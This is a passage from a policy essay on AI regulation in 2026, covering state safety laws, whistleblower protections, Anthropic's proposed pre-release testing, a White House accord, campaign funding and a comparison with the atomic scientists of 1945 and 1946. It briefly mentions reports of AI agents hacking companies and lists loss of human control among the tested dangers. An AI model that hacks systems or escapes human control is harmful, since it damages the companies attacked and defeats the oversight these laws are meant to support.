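These protections cover staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, not most engineers. The law also doesn't list private nonprofits among the parties staff can safely report to, so it may not cover contacts like those with METR that were in dispute at OpenAI in October 2026.

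The resemblance between the letter and the law doesn't prove that one led to the other, because SB 1047 had also protected whistleblowers and many American laws do so in other industries. But the letter and the scandal over OpenAI's exit agreements gave legislators a recent example of why AI workers might need this protection. Whistleblower protections were in SB 53 from the start, along with a plan for public computing, and Wiener added the transparency duties later.

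It is harder to find evidence that staff persuaded a governor to accept a rule that companies strongly opposed. More than 100 staff supported SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed it. The three laws that governors signed required much less of developers, and Anthropic supported all of them. This is consistent with industry consent mattering more than staff testimony.

But three laws and a veto can't settle the question. The later bills addressed some of Newsom's objections, and AI had become more capable by then. The bills also didn't need every company's agreement. Investors in AI fought the RAISE Act, and Hochul signed it anyway, though only after the sponsors had weakened it. Perhaps a governor needs one large developer to say that a law is workable, so that its rivals can't claim it would destroy the industry. Staff may have helped persuade Anthropic to take that position, but its founders already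 worried about safety when they started the company.

On 3 September 2026, the sponsors of all three laws urged developers to immediately negotiate a shared limit on the pace of AI development and to let third parties verify it. None of the laws requires this. The sponsors called reports of AI agents hacking companies "a warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They did not want a negotiated limit to replace legislation, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

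These legislators already believed that AI was dangerous and had shown that they could pass laws about it. They turned to the companies because legislation is slow, and further persuasion would not change that. They also had no power to exempt the companies from federal competition law.

### When a developer asks for stricter rules

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why Anthropic changed what it lobbied for. In 2023 and 2024, the company thought AI might eventually help people make biological weapons, but it didn't know how such dangers would appear or how best to test for them. A detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required developers to disclose what they were doing, and it says it helped pass SB 53, RAISE and SB 315.

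The Mythos model's skill at finding weaknesses in software then convinced Amodei that transparency was no longer enough. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which governments test before anyone may fly in them. Under Anthropic's proposal, a qualified outside body would test the most powerful models for four dangers:

- help with cyberattacks
- help with biological weapons
- loss of human control
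- automated AI research that could make the other three worse

The government could block a model that failed. Anthropic promised substantial financial backing for the proposal.

A company may have selfish reasons to want regulation. One of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed thought large developers might ask governments to require what they already do, so that they pay nothing extra while their competitors catch up. Another doubted that this mattered much, because a single training run could cost billions, which already keeps most competitors out. Wei and colleagues also report that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private.

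The proposal goes further than what Anthropic already does, since it would let an official stop a release that the company wanted. But it would also bind Anthropic's rivals, so Anthropic's lobbying for it doesn't show that its leaders would be careful even if its rivals weren't.

Staff may have their best chance of influencing regulation by persuading their employer to support it. Executives can ask for a rule that burdens every developer equally without risking falling behind competitors. Staff who want their employer to support a bill are also asking for far less than staff who want it to pause. The July 2026 letter on pacing made this easier kind of request, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. But a company's support is only useful if somebody in government wants to act on it.

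### A president who does not want limits

Donald Trump has mostly not wanted to regulate AI. In September 2026, Axios reported his view that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president. Two weeks later, the Associated Press reported his promise never to "stifle" AI. However, Amodei credits the administration with an executive order that moved slightly towards a larger role for government.

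On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

The accord needed every company's signature, so it couldn't require more than the least willing company would accept, and Zuckerberg had opposed a coordinated slowdown earlier that month. An outside auditor could still help if it published its findings, because customers and shareholders might then punish a company for a bad report, even though the government could not.

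The federal government could also undo state AI laws. Some Republicans wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate rejected this 99 to 1 in July 2025. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Federal judges may therefore decide how much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act survives, and Manne's course suggests that their views on regulation could affect their rulings.

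Lotz reports that Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. A federal law that overrode state laws could be weaker than the laws it replaced, so people who persuade Congress to act could end up with less regulation than before.

### Votes and campaign money

Politicians who don't care about AI may still act if it wins them votes. In 2026 Common Dreams reported that 68% of American voters backed a bill to pause AI. But people who tell a pollster they support a bill can still choose a candidate based on other issues, such as the price of food.

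Suppose a member of Congress has 200,000 voters, of whom 68% want a pause and the rest oppose it. If 1% of the supporters would change their vote over the issue, backing a pause gains the member 1,360 votes. If 3% of the opponents would change theirs, perhaps because they work in technology, backing it loses 1,920. The member does better by opposing a policy that two-thirds of the voters want. A campaign for a pause would therefore gain more by making its existing supporters care enough to vote on the issue than by winning over a few more people.

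Campaign money can have the same effect as those determined opponents. In August 2025, supporters of light AI regulation started Leading the Future, a political fund backed by more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. The fund's first target was Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

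Campaign money can influence politicians before anyone spends it. In 2023, Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would oppose candidates who threatened America's technological future. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. A legislator who reads such an announcement may decide not to sponsor a bill, and campaign spending records would not show that influence.

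Anthropic's donation gives worried legislators some protection against this, but it also makes politicians on both sides of the argument partly dependent on AI companies' money. A politician who relies on Anthropic's support may hesitate to vote for a rule that Anthropic opposes. Staff can donate too, and those who own shares in a developer have far more to give than most campaigners.

By the end of November 2026, after the congressional elections, Lotz expected the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and found that calls for new restrictions on AI were building. A shift in Congress can change who chairs the committees, which bills reach a vote and which executives have to testify. But a bill such as the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would still need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of the votes in both houses to override his veto.

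The elections are also poor evidence that voters have changed their minds about AI. The president's party usually loses seats at this point in his term, whatever people think of any single issue. A candidate who won or lost a close race because of a position on AI would be better evidence, but even then it would be hard to separate the effect of voters' opinions from the effect of the advertising the two funds paid for.

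### The atomic scientists in 1945 and 1946

Scientists who built the atomic bomb, an earlier dangerous technology, failed to influence one government decision but succeeded with another a year later. In June 1945, a committee of scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, urged the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. The committee feared that a surprise attack would start an arms race, and suggested demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first.

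The government's scientific advisers, including Robert Oppenheimer, replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. In July another physicist, Leo Szilard, collected 70 signatures on a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had heard the full surrender terms and refused them. The scientists sent it through official channels, where General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held it up. Truman probably never saw it, and on 6 August the United States bombed Hiroshima.

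Two months later, the War Department backed a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in controlling atomic energy and punished scientists severely for breaking secrecy. This time the scientists could speak publicly. They formed associations, moved some of their members to Washington and explained atomic physics to legislators and journalists. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill for civilian control. Truman supported it and signed it as the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. A commission of five civilians took over from the army the following January.

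The scientists had more influence in 1946 than in 1945 because circumstances had changed, not because they had become more persuasive. In 1945 a few officials decided in secret, during the war, to use the atomic bomb, and the scientists disagreed among themselves about what to do. In 1946 Congress had to choose in public between two bills on atomic energy, and most legislators knew they didn't understand the subject. The scientists also had allies with their own reasons to want civilian control, including the president, who did not want the army in charge.

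The scientists who campaigned for civilian control of atomic energy won less than many of them had hoped. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 kept strict secrecy, Congress gave the armed forces a formal channel to the Atomic Energy Commission, and the United States went on building more bombs. Changing who controlled the technology was easier than limiting it. State AI laws have followed a similar pattern so far, because they give officials information about powerful models without restricting how fast developers build them.

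AI staff face commercial opposition that the scientists of 1946 did not. The scientists' main opponent was the War Department, because no company yet made money from atomic energy on anything like the scale of today's AI industry. But some AI staff can reach officials more easily than Szilard, who had to send his petition through the people building the bomb. A safety researcher in California who fears that an unreleased model could cause a catastrophe can report the risk directly to the state's attorney general.
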